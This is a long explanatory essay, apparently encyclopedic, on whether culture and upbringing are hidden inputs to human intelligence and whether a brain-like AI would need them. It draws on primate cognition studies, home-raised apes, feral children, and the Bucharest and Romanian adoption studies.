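# Culture and upbringing as hidden inputs to human intelligence, and whether a brain-like AI would need them

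## The argument from the brain's efficiency, and the inputs it may leave out

Human intelligence depends on both the brain a baby is born with and what other people then provide: a language, tools, numbers, schooling, and nearly two decades of care and practice. Psychologists and anthropologists have long asked how much each contributes to an adult's ability. The question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because some researchers expect that a machine running a learning procedure like the brain's would soon become as capable as a person, or far more capable. They cite the brain as proof that such a procedure exists. Critics reply that no one has ever seen a brain achieve very much without other people.

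A *learning algorithm* is the set of rules by which a brain or machine changes itself in response to experience. *Learned content* is what it acquires that way, such as knowledge, skills and habits of thought. Twins raised apart in Lisbon and Osaka have nearly the same learning algorithm, but one learns Portuguese and the other Japanese. In a neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, the learned content is stored in adjustable numbers called *weights*. Anyone with the file can copy the weights exactly, but no one can copy a language from a twin's brain that way.

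*Capacity* is what a learner could learn to do with suitable experience, and *competence* is what the learner can do now. A healthy newborn, for example, has the capacity to drive a bus but not yet the competence.

*Cumulative culture* is knowledge and technique that generations have improved until no individual could invent it alone. *Upbringing* is the years of care, company, teaching and practice between birth and adult competence. In breadmaking, the wheat, mill, yeast and oven are part of cumulative culture, and the afternoons a child spends learning to knead are part of upbringing. A library can provide a great deal of culture without providing any upbringing.

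### From a small genome to a sudden jump

The argument from the brain's efficiency goes as follows.

1. A human brain reaches general competence on modest amounts of energy and data.
2. The design of that brain fits in a small genome.
3. So a compact, efficient learning algorithm exists.
4. Existing computers could run that algorithm.
5. So its discovery could bring a sudden jump in AI capability.

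Steven Byrnes defends most of these steps in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), arguing for some at length and presenting others as guesses. Byrnes has in mind a *brain-like AI*, which would run a learning algorithm similar in kind to the human brain's and start from random settings, with no human knowledge in it. Each step rests on its own evidence, so any one could be wrong even if the others were right.

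The energy figure is the least controversial. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so over eighteen years it uses about three megawatt-hours, which is less than an average American household uses in four months. *Sample efficiency* means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and by the usual count people need very little. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and sees around 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words by adulthood at sixteen waking hours a day. The largest language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which is fifty thousand times as much at the low end and about a million times as much near the top.

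That premise would fail if the count missed most of what a child takes in. Patel allows that sight, sound and touch could bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But blind people and deaf people have the same general intelligence as anyone else, and a deaf person who only signs and reads takes in far fewer than 200 million words. This is a good reply to the claim that the sheer amount of sensation makes people intelligent, but it doesn't show that a deaf child could develop the same intelligence without people who sign.

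The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome comes to roughly 750 megabytes. A brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. That leaves about one bit of genome for every 17,000 synapses, and the genome also has to specify the rest of the body. It is too small to list the connections one by one, but it can hold rules for growing a brain that then adjusts itself. Byrnes argues that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, and that not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design, unmodified, went on to develop farming, science, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah.

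A small genome can still hold many separate tricks, though. Only one or two per cent of the human genome codes for proteins, but that part alone would fill several thousand printed pages. A genome can also be short because it doesn't need to encode what every child encounters anyway, such as light, gravity and people talking.

Even if the brain is efficient and its design is small, something other than a superior algorithm might explain the efficiency. Evolution might have given people a head start, a possibility that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company SSI, considered in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He found it plausible for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years, but implausible for mathematics and programming, which are recent. If people learn those well too, he said, they "might have just better machine learning,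 period". This is probably the best argument for inferring a better algorithm from the brain's efficiency, but almost nobody learns mathematics or programming without teachers or books.

The brain's size may also help explain its efficiency, since larger networks need less data and the brain's 100 trillion synapses far outnumber the five trillion or so weights that Patel attributes to the leading models. Patel uses the published scaling laws to argue that size contributes too little to explain the gap. In these laws, a model's error is the sum of a term that shrinks as the model grows and a term that shrinks as its data grow. Even an infinitely large model would remove only the size term, which would cut the data it needs by a factor of about ten, while the gap is a factor of thousands to millions.

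We can mostly only guess whether existing computers could run the algorithm. Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card would be enough, even for training. Sutskever also takes people as proof that better learning is possible, but he warns that neurons may do more computation than anyone supposes. If they do, the algorithm could exist and be compact but still need too much computation for existing computers.

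An algorithm that needs little compute also need not arrive suddenly. Byrnes expects such an AI to go from seeming irrelevant to far outperforming people in two years at most. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replied that weaker versions would come first, and that someone would run an inefficient early version on an enormous cluster, or combine it with language models, more than a year before anyone had the version that fits on a gaming card. The commenter also doubted that an algorithm with a simple core would be quick to develop, since the core of modern language models could be explained in thirty pages, yet those models took many years of research.

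### The hidden-input objection

All of this treats the brain as the only thing that goes in. According to the *hidden-input objection*, people overstate the brain's efficiency because they leave culture and upbringing out of the account. The AI researcher François Chollet pressed a version of it in a 2017 essay. In premises:

1. Adult competence depends on accumulated culture and a long upbringing.
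2. These inputs are large or slow to supply.
3. A brain-like AI would need equivalents of them.
4. So the algorithm alone would not quickly yield capable agents.

Farming, science and rockets, for example, each took many brains of the same design. People with much the same brain design lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, so a new learning algorithm seems unlikely to explain why farming began. The energy figure is also incomplete, because three megawatt-hours covers the child's brain but not the brains of the parents, teachers and authors the child learned from.

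Each of these premises could also be false on its own. Adult competence might depend less on culture than it seems to, since children invent some things that nobody taught them. Childhood may also be long for reasons that have little to do with learning, such as the time it takes to grow a body.

The inputs might instead matter but be easy to supply. Although culture is enormous, much of it is already digital. An upbringing takes years but provides relatively little raw data. Patel adds a teenager's sixteen years of earlier experience to twenty hours of driving practice, and the total is still at least a thousand to ten thousand times less than the data Waymo and Tesla have needed to train their cars. So if upbringing is hard to supply, the difficulty must be the time it takes, or the need for people to choose what a child encounters and correct mistakes. A machine might need less time (Byrnes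 expects a couple of weeks), and one upbringing could serve any number of machines, since their owners can copy the weights afterwards.

A brain-like AI may also need only some of what a child needs. Byrnes imagines AIs that have never encountered cryptocurrency, spend a day reading about it and playing with the code, and then understand it better than any expert. Byrnes thus accepts that such AIs would learn from what people have written, but disputes how much time and teaching they would need. A more radical view would be that a machine could work everything out by trial and error, as some programs have done in board games.

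The conclusion then depends on what counts as "capable". Sutskever pictures a first superintelligence as a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who doesn't know very much and has yet to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Such a system would have the capacity to learn from the start but would gain competence job by job. Its initial lack of knowledge may be less reassuring than it sounds because, as Patel pointed out in the same conversation, copies could learn different jobs at the same time and pool the results.

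### Turing's isolated man and his child machine

A compact algorithm is compatible with the need for an extensive education, and Alan Turing, the British mathematician and pioneer of computing, accepted both. In *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he suggested that the infant human cortex is an "unorganized machine", and he described simple artificial ones that a teacher could train by rewards and punishments. He also held that human intelligence can realize its potential only with suitable education.

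Turing wrote there that an isolated man "does not develop any intellectual power". Sterrett, in *Turing and the Integration of Human and Machine Intelligence*, takes him to mean isolation from other people, so even a lifetime of trial and error in nature would not be enough. A person has to live among others and spend the first two decades learning their skills. Only after that might he do some research and add "a very few discoveries" for others to learn. Turing therefore credited the search for new techniques to the human community as a whole.

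Sterrett also points to Turing's thought experiment about a wolf that acquires a human cortex by mutation. Turing saw little reason to think the wolf would gain any advantage. If the mutation spread through a small community of wolves that already had speech, they might gain some advantage because they could pass information from one generation to the next. Turing fairly called this "rather speculative", but the example clearly illustrates the hidden-input objection's prediction that a good brain would bring little advantage on its own.

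In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing asked how to program a machine that could pass for a person in conversation. He guessed that it would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own pace of a thousand digits a day, sixty workers would need fifty years to write the program, even if they discarded nothing. He wrote that an adult mind comes from its initial state, its education and its other experience. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

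Turing's argument is a short version of the efficiency argument, and it includes the comparison of hardware, since the parts of 1950 machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. But Turing treated educating the machine as a separate part of the work. As a first approximation, he assumed it would take about as much effort as educating a human child. He gave no evidence for this, and he kept the thousandfold speed as a margin of safety rather than using it to shorten the schooling. He also expected that an experimenter would have to build and teach more than one child machine before finding a good one.

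Turing thought rewards and punishments could make up only part of that teaching. If a teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would "probably feel very sore indeed". So the machine would need another channel, such as a language, though it could do without legs and perhaps without eyes. Turing's example was Helen Keller, the American author who lost her sight and hearing in infancy and whose education succeeded because she and her teacher could communicate in both directions. Patel cites deaf and blind people to show how little sensory data intelligence requires, whereas Turing concluded from a very similar case that it requires a teacher.

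### Changing one input at a time

A decisive test would take identical brains and vary whether they were raised with culture and with care. Nobody may do that to children, so the available evidence comes from scattered accidents, field studies and computer experiments in which one input differs and the others stay roughly the same.

To see how much a different brain matters, researchers have given chimpanzees and toddlers the same tests, and a few families have raised young apes at home. But an ape in a human household also differs from a child in its hands, throat and pace of growth, and the family may not treat it quite as they would a child. Severely neglected children differ from other children in their upbringing, but neglect tends to come with hunger and illness and can itself harm the brain. A child who never catches up may therefore have lost some mental capacity as well as missing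 out on teaching. The deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a shared language lacked a large part of culture but had much of the rest, including families, gestures and eventually each other.

Studies of childhood among foragers and in schools compare children with roughly similar brains and show how long skills take to learn in different cultures, though physical limits such as short arms can also slow a child's progress at hunting. Explorers stranded in unfamiliar country had adult brains and complete upbringings but lacked local knowledge. They were also cold, sick and starving, which impairs reasoning.

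A more general difficulty is that nobody can separate a ten-year-old's innate abilities from the effects of ten years of experience. Experience physically shapes the brain, and human brains evolved among people who were already learning from one another.

Experiments on machines can be controlled much more tightly. Programmers can remove every human game from a Go program's training, or limit a language model to about as many words as a child encounters, without changing anything else. But these programs are not brains, and a result about one learning algorithm may not apply to another. The proposal to train a brain-like AI from random settings to adult competence in weeks would avoid that problem, but nobody has the algorithm.

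## Toddlers and apes on the same tests, and apes raised in human homes

People have brains about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If a larger brain simply improved every kind of thinking, even a small child should beat a chimpanzee by about the same margin at everything. The *cultural intelligence hypothesis* is instead that people differ from other apes mainly in early-emerging skills for learning from and with others. Children later use those skills to learn mathematics or engineering from the surrounding culture. Tomasello and Moll (2010), in *The Gap is Social*, accept that it follows that a child raised alone on a desert island, or by chimpanzees, would think much like an ape. A machine with the brain's learning algorithm and nobody to learn from would be in that child's position.

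### Sixteen tasks and three species

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared the two ideas by giving the same sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees averaged ten years old and lived in African sanctuaries, while the orangutans averaged six and lived in an Indonesian care centre. Each participant did all the tasks with one human experimenter, which took three to five hours over several days.

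The children had been walking and talking for about a year but were still years away from reading and school. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts that children of that age should handle objects about as well as apes do but already be far better at dealing with people. If humans instead had a general advantage in thinking, it would appear equally in both.

Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward as its container moved, choosing the larger of two amounts, using a noise to locate a reward, and raking in a reward with a stick. The other six concerned people, and included copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze, and working out what a person was trying and failing to do. *Social learning* (learning by watching, copying or being taught by others) had its own scale.

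| Correct responses (%) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that these results strongly supported the cultural intelligence hypothesis and did not support the idea that humans have a general advantage in intelligence.

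The results on individual tasks are less clear-cut. Chimpanzees beat the children at raking in a reward by 74 per cent to 23. Without that task, the children lead on causality by about 80 per cent to 63. The researchers acknowledged that people might therefore specialise in understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

The social gap also depends heavily on the social learning scale, which had only three trials. Each social scale counts equally, so this one accounts for about two-thirds of the 38-point difference between children and chimpanzees. All three species did about equally well when they had to point to the cup with the reward.

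### Human testers, unequal childhoods and a single age

De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) objected in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* that only the children were dealing with their own species. The children also had a parent beside them and heard spoken instructions, while the apes were alone and confined. Apes copy one another well enough to keep up local traditions in the wild, and in experiments they have passed techniques from group to group.

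In a published reply, Herrmann's team argued that a parent's presence or a cage would affect physical and social tasks alike, so only the species of the tester could explain a gap on the social tasks. But the children had been shyer than the apes with new people and objects, and shyness did not predict anyone's social scores. The team also knew of one study that directly compared human and ape demonstrators and found no difference, though a single study is limited evidence. Haun (2016) later acknowledged that an experiment with ape demonstrators, and with the same barriers for everyone, might find that apes and children copy similarly.

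The reply also changed what the social learning score seems to mean. Herrmann's team described apes as skilled social learners that often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, whereas children more often copy the demonstrator's exact method. This preference could matter a great deal over a lifetime, because a child who copies exactly can learn techniques before understanding what they are for. A preference would also be much easier to give to a machine than a missing mental ability.

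A harder problem is that the apes and children were raised differently. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) compare such studies to early American army intelligence tests, in which recent immigrants did badly partly because they didn't know the language and customs. Most of the apes in these studies had missed the daily pointing, showing and give-and-take that European toddlers get. In one older experiment, which tested whether apes and children could use a pointing gesture to find hidden objects, the children did better on average. But two apes that had grown up in human surroundings, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, did about as well as the children.

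Leavens and colleagues reject the comparison in the 2007 study, among others. They overstate part of their case by complaining that only the apes sat behind barriers, because the children in that study sat behind a window too. Tomasello and Call (2008), answering similar complaints, found no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence that apes raised by people have more. That is a fair defence of testing captive apes, but it also supports the critics' point that upbringing affects the scores.

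The children had all been two and a half, while the chimpanzees had ranged from three to 21. Wobber (2014), in *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, dealt with this by testing 48 children and 49 chimpanzees and bonobos at the ages of two, three and four. The children were ahead on social tasks at two. On physical tasks they were level with the apes at two, ahead at three and far ahead at four, while the apes' scores barely changed. Wobber's team also followed 44 young apes for three years. Some skills appeared late, such as using tools at about seven, but even the eight-year-olds generally did not copy a demonstrated action.

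Most of these apes were orphans, so the team compared thirteen of them with thirteen apes whose mothers had raised them. The two groups did equally well on social tasks, but the orphans did worse on physical ones. Losing a chimpanzee mother therefore doesn't seem to explain the low social scores. The comparison can't show what a human upbringing would have done.

The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts the widening gap on the physical tasks, because children learn many words, games and ways of counting from other people between the ages of two and four. But their brains are also growing, and greater capacity alone would produce the same pattern.

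The tests may also be poor measures of general ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that macaques and baboons, which have smaller brains than apes, scored largely like apes on the same tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If ravens and chimpanzees score alike on these tasks, then a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that the two have equal general ability.

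### Whether people simply process more information

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) defend a version of the general explanation in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They use "information capacity" to mean how much information a mind can store, and pass between systems such as memory and attention, in a given time. They argue that genetic change increased this capacity throughout the human mind, and that the increase led to language, tools and social reasoning.

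Their best evidence comes from tasks with no social content. In one, an animal finds food under the odd one out of three wooden objects. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90 per cent correct and monkeys 3,508, but children aged three to five took about 203 and six-year-olds about 96. People can keep track of twelve cards in the game of matching pairs, while chimpanzees and macaques struggle with four. But a child of five has usually played many games of this kind with adults, so these results don't isolate innate ability.

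Cantlon and Piantadosi use the sequence ABAB to show how a difference in the amount of memory could produce something as new as grammar. Neither AB nor ABA contains the repeated pair, so a learner that can hold only three items at a time cannot find the rule "repeat AB". They checked the idea with a computer model that looks for the shortest program able to generate a sequence. If the program is shorter than the sequence, the learner has found a pattern and can extend it. Generally, no such program existed until the model could hold more than four or five items, so with less memory even an ideal learner could only memorize the sequence.

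They also cite a theorem about computers. If a machine's working memory is smaller than log(log *n*) for an input of length *n*, it can recognize only *regular languages*, which are patterns that a fixed number of memory states can handle. It can check that A and B alternate, for example, but it can't check that a string of As of any length is followed by exactly as many Bs, which is the kind of matching that nested sentences require. With enough extra memory, the machine can recognize patterns that it couldn't before. The theorem is about ever longer inputs, so it shows that such a jump can happen, but not that one separated people from apes.

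On this account, copying is difficult because the learner has to take in a demonstration at someone else's pace. In a puzzle-box experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one or two stages of the solution from others, but only children aged three and four copied all three stages. This fits the account well. The 2007 result fits it less well, because the chimpanzees scored only 10 per cent even though the demonstrated solutions were simple.

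If the cultural intelligence hypothesis is right, a person without culture should do no better than an ape on most problems, and apes should lag furthest behind toddlers on tasks that involve other people. If information capacity makes the difference, that person would know very little but would still learn new rules much faster than any ape, and apes should fall behind on any task that requires holding several things in mind at once, whether or not anyone else is involved. A good test would vary the number of steps in a task separately from its social content.

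The views overlap in places, and Cantlon and Piantadosi call theirs compatible with versions of the cultural hypothesis in which evolution expanded learning and memory generally. But the difference has practical consequences for building a machine. Engineers already know how to add memory and faster connections, so if capacity was what mattered, anyone with the algorithm might reach the human range by running it on enough hardware, though the machine would still need something worth learning. If people instead depend on special skills for learning from others, a bigger machine without those skills might learn little even from a patient teacher.

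### Gua, Viki and Kanzi

Raising an ape like a child changes its upbringing but not its genes. According to *What's Special about Human Imitation*, the most extreme hope for such experiments is that growing up among people would transform an ape's mental development and make it more human.

In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took in Gua, a seven-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months alongside their son Donald, who was ten months old at the start. They tried to treat the two alike. Gua learned to eat with a spoon and respond to dozens of spoken phrases, and at first she was ahead of Donald. Leavens and colleagues note that she would point to her nose when someone asked where it was. But she never spoke a word, and Donald was the better mimic, copying even her food bark.

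Keith and Catherine Hayes went further with Viki, a chimpanzee who was born in 1947 and died at about seven. They adopted her soon after birth and spent years trying to teach her to talk, at first by moving her lips with their fingers, but she managed only a few hoarse words, including "mama", "papa" and "cup". Her failure to learn more is poor evidence about her intelligence, because chimpanzees have little voluntary control over their voices. Viki did much better with her hands and learned to copy many actions when the Hayeses told her "Do this".

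Kanzi, a bonobo born in 1980, used *lexigrams*, abstract symbols on a keyboard that stand for words, so he didn't need to speak. The psychologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh was trying to teach them to his adoptive mother, Matata, who made little progress. Kanzi, who was there only because Matata was, picked them up without being taught. He eventually used a few hundred and understood a good deal of spoken English.

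Savage-Rumbaugh's team compared Kanzi with a two-year-old girl on 660 spoken requests, many of them odd enough that he couldn't have guessed what to do from routine. Kanzi carried out about 72 per cent correctly and the girl about 66 per cent. He could tell a request to put water in the Coke from one to put Coke in the water. But he had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute to the number of things he had to keep in mind.

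Kanzi was much further behind in what he produced. Over nine months, the girl's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (words or meaningful parts of words), while his stayed at about 1.15. Cantlon and Piantadosi give both learners' ages as two, but Kanzi was about eight, so he had already had several times as long to learn.

Two late studies suggest that earlier tests had underestimated Kanzi, who died in March 2025. In the first, published that year, Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye hid treats under cups in front of Kanzi and two other bonobos. The bonobos pointed to the right cup sooner and more often when their human partner hadn't seen where the treat went. Apes had seemed weakest at this kind of social understanding.

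In the second, from 2026, Amalia Bastos and Krupenye tested Kanzi with pretend juice. An experimenter pretended to pour juice into two empty cups, pretended to empty one of them, and asked him where the juice was. About two-thirds of the time, he chose the cup that should still have been full, when guessing would have given half. When offered a choice between real and pretend juice, he usually took the real juice, so he probably hadn't mistaken one for the other. Nobody knows whether his upbringing gave him this ability or just gave him a way to show it.

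A human upbringing can therefore raise an ape's competence a lot. Leavens and colleagues report that virtually every language-trained or home-raised ape points to inform people or to share interest in something, which other researchers had considered uniquely human. Still, no ape has progressed to conversation or schoolwork. Tomasello and Moll describe an experiment in which an adult suddenly stopped taking part in a task or game shared with a young chimpanzee raised by people. None of the three chimpanzees tested tried to get the adult to start again, whereas every toddler in a matching study did so at least once.

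Upbringing isn't enough, then, without a suitable brain. This supports the view that the learning algorithm matters, since teaching can't make up for the wrong one, but it doesn't show that the right algorithm would work without teaching.

### Whether children inherit imitation or learn it

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes doubts that evolution gave children special skills for learning from others. She calls imitation and mindreading (working out what other people think and want) "cognitive gadgets" and argues that children learn them from other people, much as they learn to read.

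Heyes argues that imitation, though itself a way of learning, can be learned through ordinary association. A baby can't see its own face, so it has no obvious way to match a frown it sees to a frown it makes. But adults constantly copy babies. When a baby frowns and its father frowns back, the baby sees a frown while feeling itself make one. After enough repetitions, seeing a frown can be enough to make the baby frown.

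Birch and Heyes (2020), in *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, explain how such gadgets could have arisen without genes for them. Genetic evolution gave early humans longer childhoods and more powerful general abilities, such as working memory and self-control. Parents passed useful skills to their children, and the skills spread because skilled families had more surviving children. Children then learned whom to watch by noticing whom their parents watched, and later worked out explicit rules about which expert to copy for which skill. Once people could choose among many experts, small improvements spread as fast as an expert could attract pupils, without waiting for anyone to have more children. Groups refined imitation and mindreading in the same way. They offer this as a plausible hypothesis, and much of it concerns behaviour hundreds of thousands of years ago that left few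 traces.

If newborns can imitate, they are very unlikely to have learned it. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that babies a few weeks old copy adults who stick out their tongues. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues followed 106 babies through their first nine weeks and found no reliable imitation of any gesture they tested. Meltzoff and others reanalysed the data and concluded that the babies did copy tongue protrusion. Even if they did, copying that one gesture is much simpler than copying how someone ties a knot.

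Michael Tomasello, who worked on the 2007 study, accepts that culture shapes much of human thought but holds that people inherit the skills and motivation for sharing goals and attention. He and Moll point to twelve-month-old infants who swap roles with an adult. After the adult has held out a basket for them to put a toy in, the infants hold out the basket themselves while looking at the adult's face. Tomasello thinks this behavior appears early enough to suggest an inherited adaptation. Heyes can reply that the infants have already had a lot of training from a year of constant adult attention.

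The ape results also fit both views. Human company did not give chimpanzees a toddler's interest in shared games. Tomasello would expect this if they lack the inherited motivation. Heyes would expect it too, because on her view they also lack the general learning power needed to acquire the gadgets. The most informative cases would be children with ordinary human brains who missed some of the usual company.

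If Tomasello is right, builders of a brain-like AI would have to find both a uniform learning algorithm of the kind Byrnes describes and the inherited machinery that makes a child attend to people and share their goals. With both, the AI could start learning from a teacher almost at once.

If Heyes is right, the algorithm could be simpler, but a new machine wouldn't yet know how to learn from others. It would need something like a baby's first years, with partners who respond to it and copy it, before it could learn much from demonstrations. Its owners might have to provide those years only once, or they might skip them by building in the ability to copy, as programmers already do when they train a machine to reproduce what people have written.

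## Children raised without care, and what they lost

François Chollet claimed in a 2017 essay that feral children, who grow up without other people, develop no human intelligence and can no longer learn language or human behaviour when they return to society. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he wrote. He held that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in civilization and its tools. He argued that AI could not rapidly make itself ever smarter, and that nobody could make an AI arbitrarily intelligent just by improving its brain, since its upbringing and surroundings would hold it back. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the essay at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) and disputes most of it.

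Chollet admitted that the evidence about such children was scarce. For his argument to hold, that evidence must show both that isolated children lack intelligence and that they lack it because they grew up without culture.

### Feral children and Genie

Most stories of children raised by animals are useless as evidence. The best-known story is about Kamala and Amala, two girls whom the missionary J. A. L. Singh said he took from a wolves' den in Bengal in 1920. Nearly everything written about them goes back to Singh. The French surgeon Serge Aroles later searched the archives and concluded that the story was a hoax.

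Victor, the "wild boy of Aveyron", came out of the woods in southern France in January 1800, aged about twelve and unable to speak. Jean Itard, a young doctor in Paris, taught him for about five years. Victor learned to recognise written words, follow simple instructions and show affection, but he hardly spoke. Nobody knows when or why he lost his family. The psychiatrist Philippe Pinel believed that Victor had a disability from birth, and some modern writers suspect autism. His parents may have abandoned him because he already didn't talk, in which case isolation did not cause his lack of speech.

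Genie, a girl from the suburbs of Los Angeles, is far better documented. Her father kept her alone in a bedroom from the age of about twenty months, strapped her to a child's toilet seat by day, and beat her when she made a noise. When social workers found her in 1970, she was thirteen, weighed about 27 kilograms and seemed to understand only a handful of words. The linguist Susan Curtiss studied her for several years. Genie learned hundreds of words and strung them together in phrases such as "applesauce buy store", but she never mastered ordinary grammar. She did much better on some tests of spatial ability, such as recognising a picture from fragments, where she scored at least as well as an adult.

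Researchers disagreed about whether Genie's brain had been normal at birth. She had needed a blood transfusion soon after she was born, and a doctor who saw her when she was ill as a baby thought she might be slow. One member of the research team took unusual patterns in her brain activity during sleep as a sign that she had been disabled from birth. Curtiss replied that Genie's mental age had risen by about a year for every year after her rescue, which she would not expect of a child with such a disability. Genie later lived in several foster homes, at least one of them abusive, and largely stopped speaking, so nobody knows how much more she could have learned.

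A pair of Czech twins recovered much better. Their stepmother had shut them away from the age of about eighteen months until they were seven. When the authorities found them in 1967, they had rickets, could barely walk and hardly spoke. By fourteen they had average IQs, and they grew up to hold jobs and start families. They had always had each other, and they had spent their first year and a half in more ordinary care.

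The cases of Genie and the twins contradict Chollet's claim that children like these develop no human intelligence and can't acquire it later. But they can't show what isolation alone does, because all three children also suffered cruelty and poor food, and a handful of cases is too few to separate the causes.

### The Bucharest trial

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is much better evidence, because its researchers randomly chose which neglected children would go to foster families. When the project began around 2000, Romania kept tens of thousands of abandoned children in institutions. In such institutions, a few staff typically looked after many children, who ate, slept and used the toilet on a fixed schedule and got little response when they cried or babbled. The Romanian official responsible for child protection invited the researchers to find out whether foster care worked better.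 Bucharest had almost no foster families, so the project recruited and paid 56. The children who weren't chosen got the same care they would have had without the study.

Nelson (2007) describes the design and first results in *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children*. The team screened 187 children from all six of the city's institutions for young children and excluded 51 for medical reasons, such as genetic syndromes and signs of fetal alcohol syndrome. They assigned the other 136, aged six months to two and a half years, by drawing names from a hat. Half went to foster families, at an average age of 21 months, and half stayed in what the researchers call usual care. The team also tested children of the same ages who lived with their own parents nearby.

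Before the draw, the institutional children averaged 74 on a *developmental quotient*, compared with 103 for the children in families. To calculate this score, a tester finds the age at which a typical child performs as well as the tested child, divides it by the tested child's real age and multiplies by 100. A child who scores 77 at 42 months is performing like a typical child of 32 months. From 54 months the team used IQ tests, on which the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

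| Average score | Usual care | Foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 months | 77 | 86 | 103 |
| 54 months | 73 | 81 | 109 |
| 18 years | 65 | 73 | 95 |

*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports that foster care was still worth nine IQ points at eighteen, nearly fourteen years after the project had handed the foster homes over to the local authorities. This is impressive, since the gains from early education programmes often fade, and the project had set out to improve children's relationships with their carers, not their IQs. The tests compare people with others of their age, so a person's score falls if they keep learning but more slowly than their peers. The lower scores at eighteen therefore don't mean that the young people had forgotten things. The project also used a different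 test at each of the three ages, which makes the scores at different ages hard to compare.

Because the children were assigned to groups by lot, the nine-point difference almost certainly reflects a real effect of foster care. If anything, it understates that effect, because the researchers kept counting children in their original groups even after their care changed. By 54 months, only 20 of the 68 children in the usual-care group still lived in an institution, since many had returned to their parents or entered the government's new foster system.

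Children were not randomly assigned to grow up in institutions or at home, so the much larger gap between these two groups is harder to explain. At eighteen, those who had ever lived in an institution scored about 26 IQ points lower on average than those raised at home. They had also weighed about 570 grams less at birth, which suggests that some of their difficulties began in the womb.

Children who reached a foster family earlier generally did better:

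| Age at placement | Children tested at 42 months | Score at 42 months | Score at 54 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 months | 14 | 94 | 85 |
| 18 to 24 months | 16 | 89 | 87 |
| 24 to 30 months | 22 | 80 | 78 |
| Over 30 months | 9 | 80 | 72 |

The team calculated that each extra month in an institution lowered a child's score by 0.85 points at 42 months and by 0.81 points at eighteen years, though the later estimate was only just statistically significant. Nelson prefers the simple conclusion that earlier placement is better, although people often cite the project as proof that a window closes at the age of two. He holds back because finding the edges of a window would take many more children. Children placed earlier had also spent longer in foster care by the time of each test. When the team compared early and late arrivals after roughly equal time in foster homes, the early ones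 scored 6.5 points higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Later care seems to have mattered too. Of the foster children tested at eighteen, only 20 had stayed with their original foster family throughout, and they had gained the most. But children with lower IQs may be harder to keep in one home, so low scores could partly explain the moves. Foster care also did not improve everything. In the most recent follow-up, *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (Mens, Jopling and colleagues, 2026), the foster group had a higher average body mass index and larger waists at about 22 than the usual-care group.

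### Romanian children adopted in Britain

After Nicolae Ceaușescu's dictatorship fell in 1989, British families adopted many children from Romanian orphanages. A long-running study has followed 165 Romanian adoptees, most of whom had entered an institution within weeks of birth and stayed for up to 43 months. Conditions were worse than in the later Bucharest trial. The children lay in cots with hardly any toys or company, and many were severely underweight. They then moved abruptly into mostly stable, well-resourced homes.

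Many of the adoptees recovered well. They had caught up a great deal by the age of six, and most of those who still had low scores in childhood reached the normal range by adulthood. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that their average IQ was 90 at eleven and tended to rise after that. Other problems lasted longer. Many children who had spent more than six months in an institution had trouble with attention, were too familiar with strangers or had symptoms like those of autism. Twenty-eight of the adoptees had autistic symptoms that met the study's threshold in childhood, and the researchers were surprised by how persistent these were.

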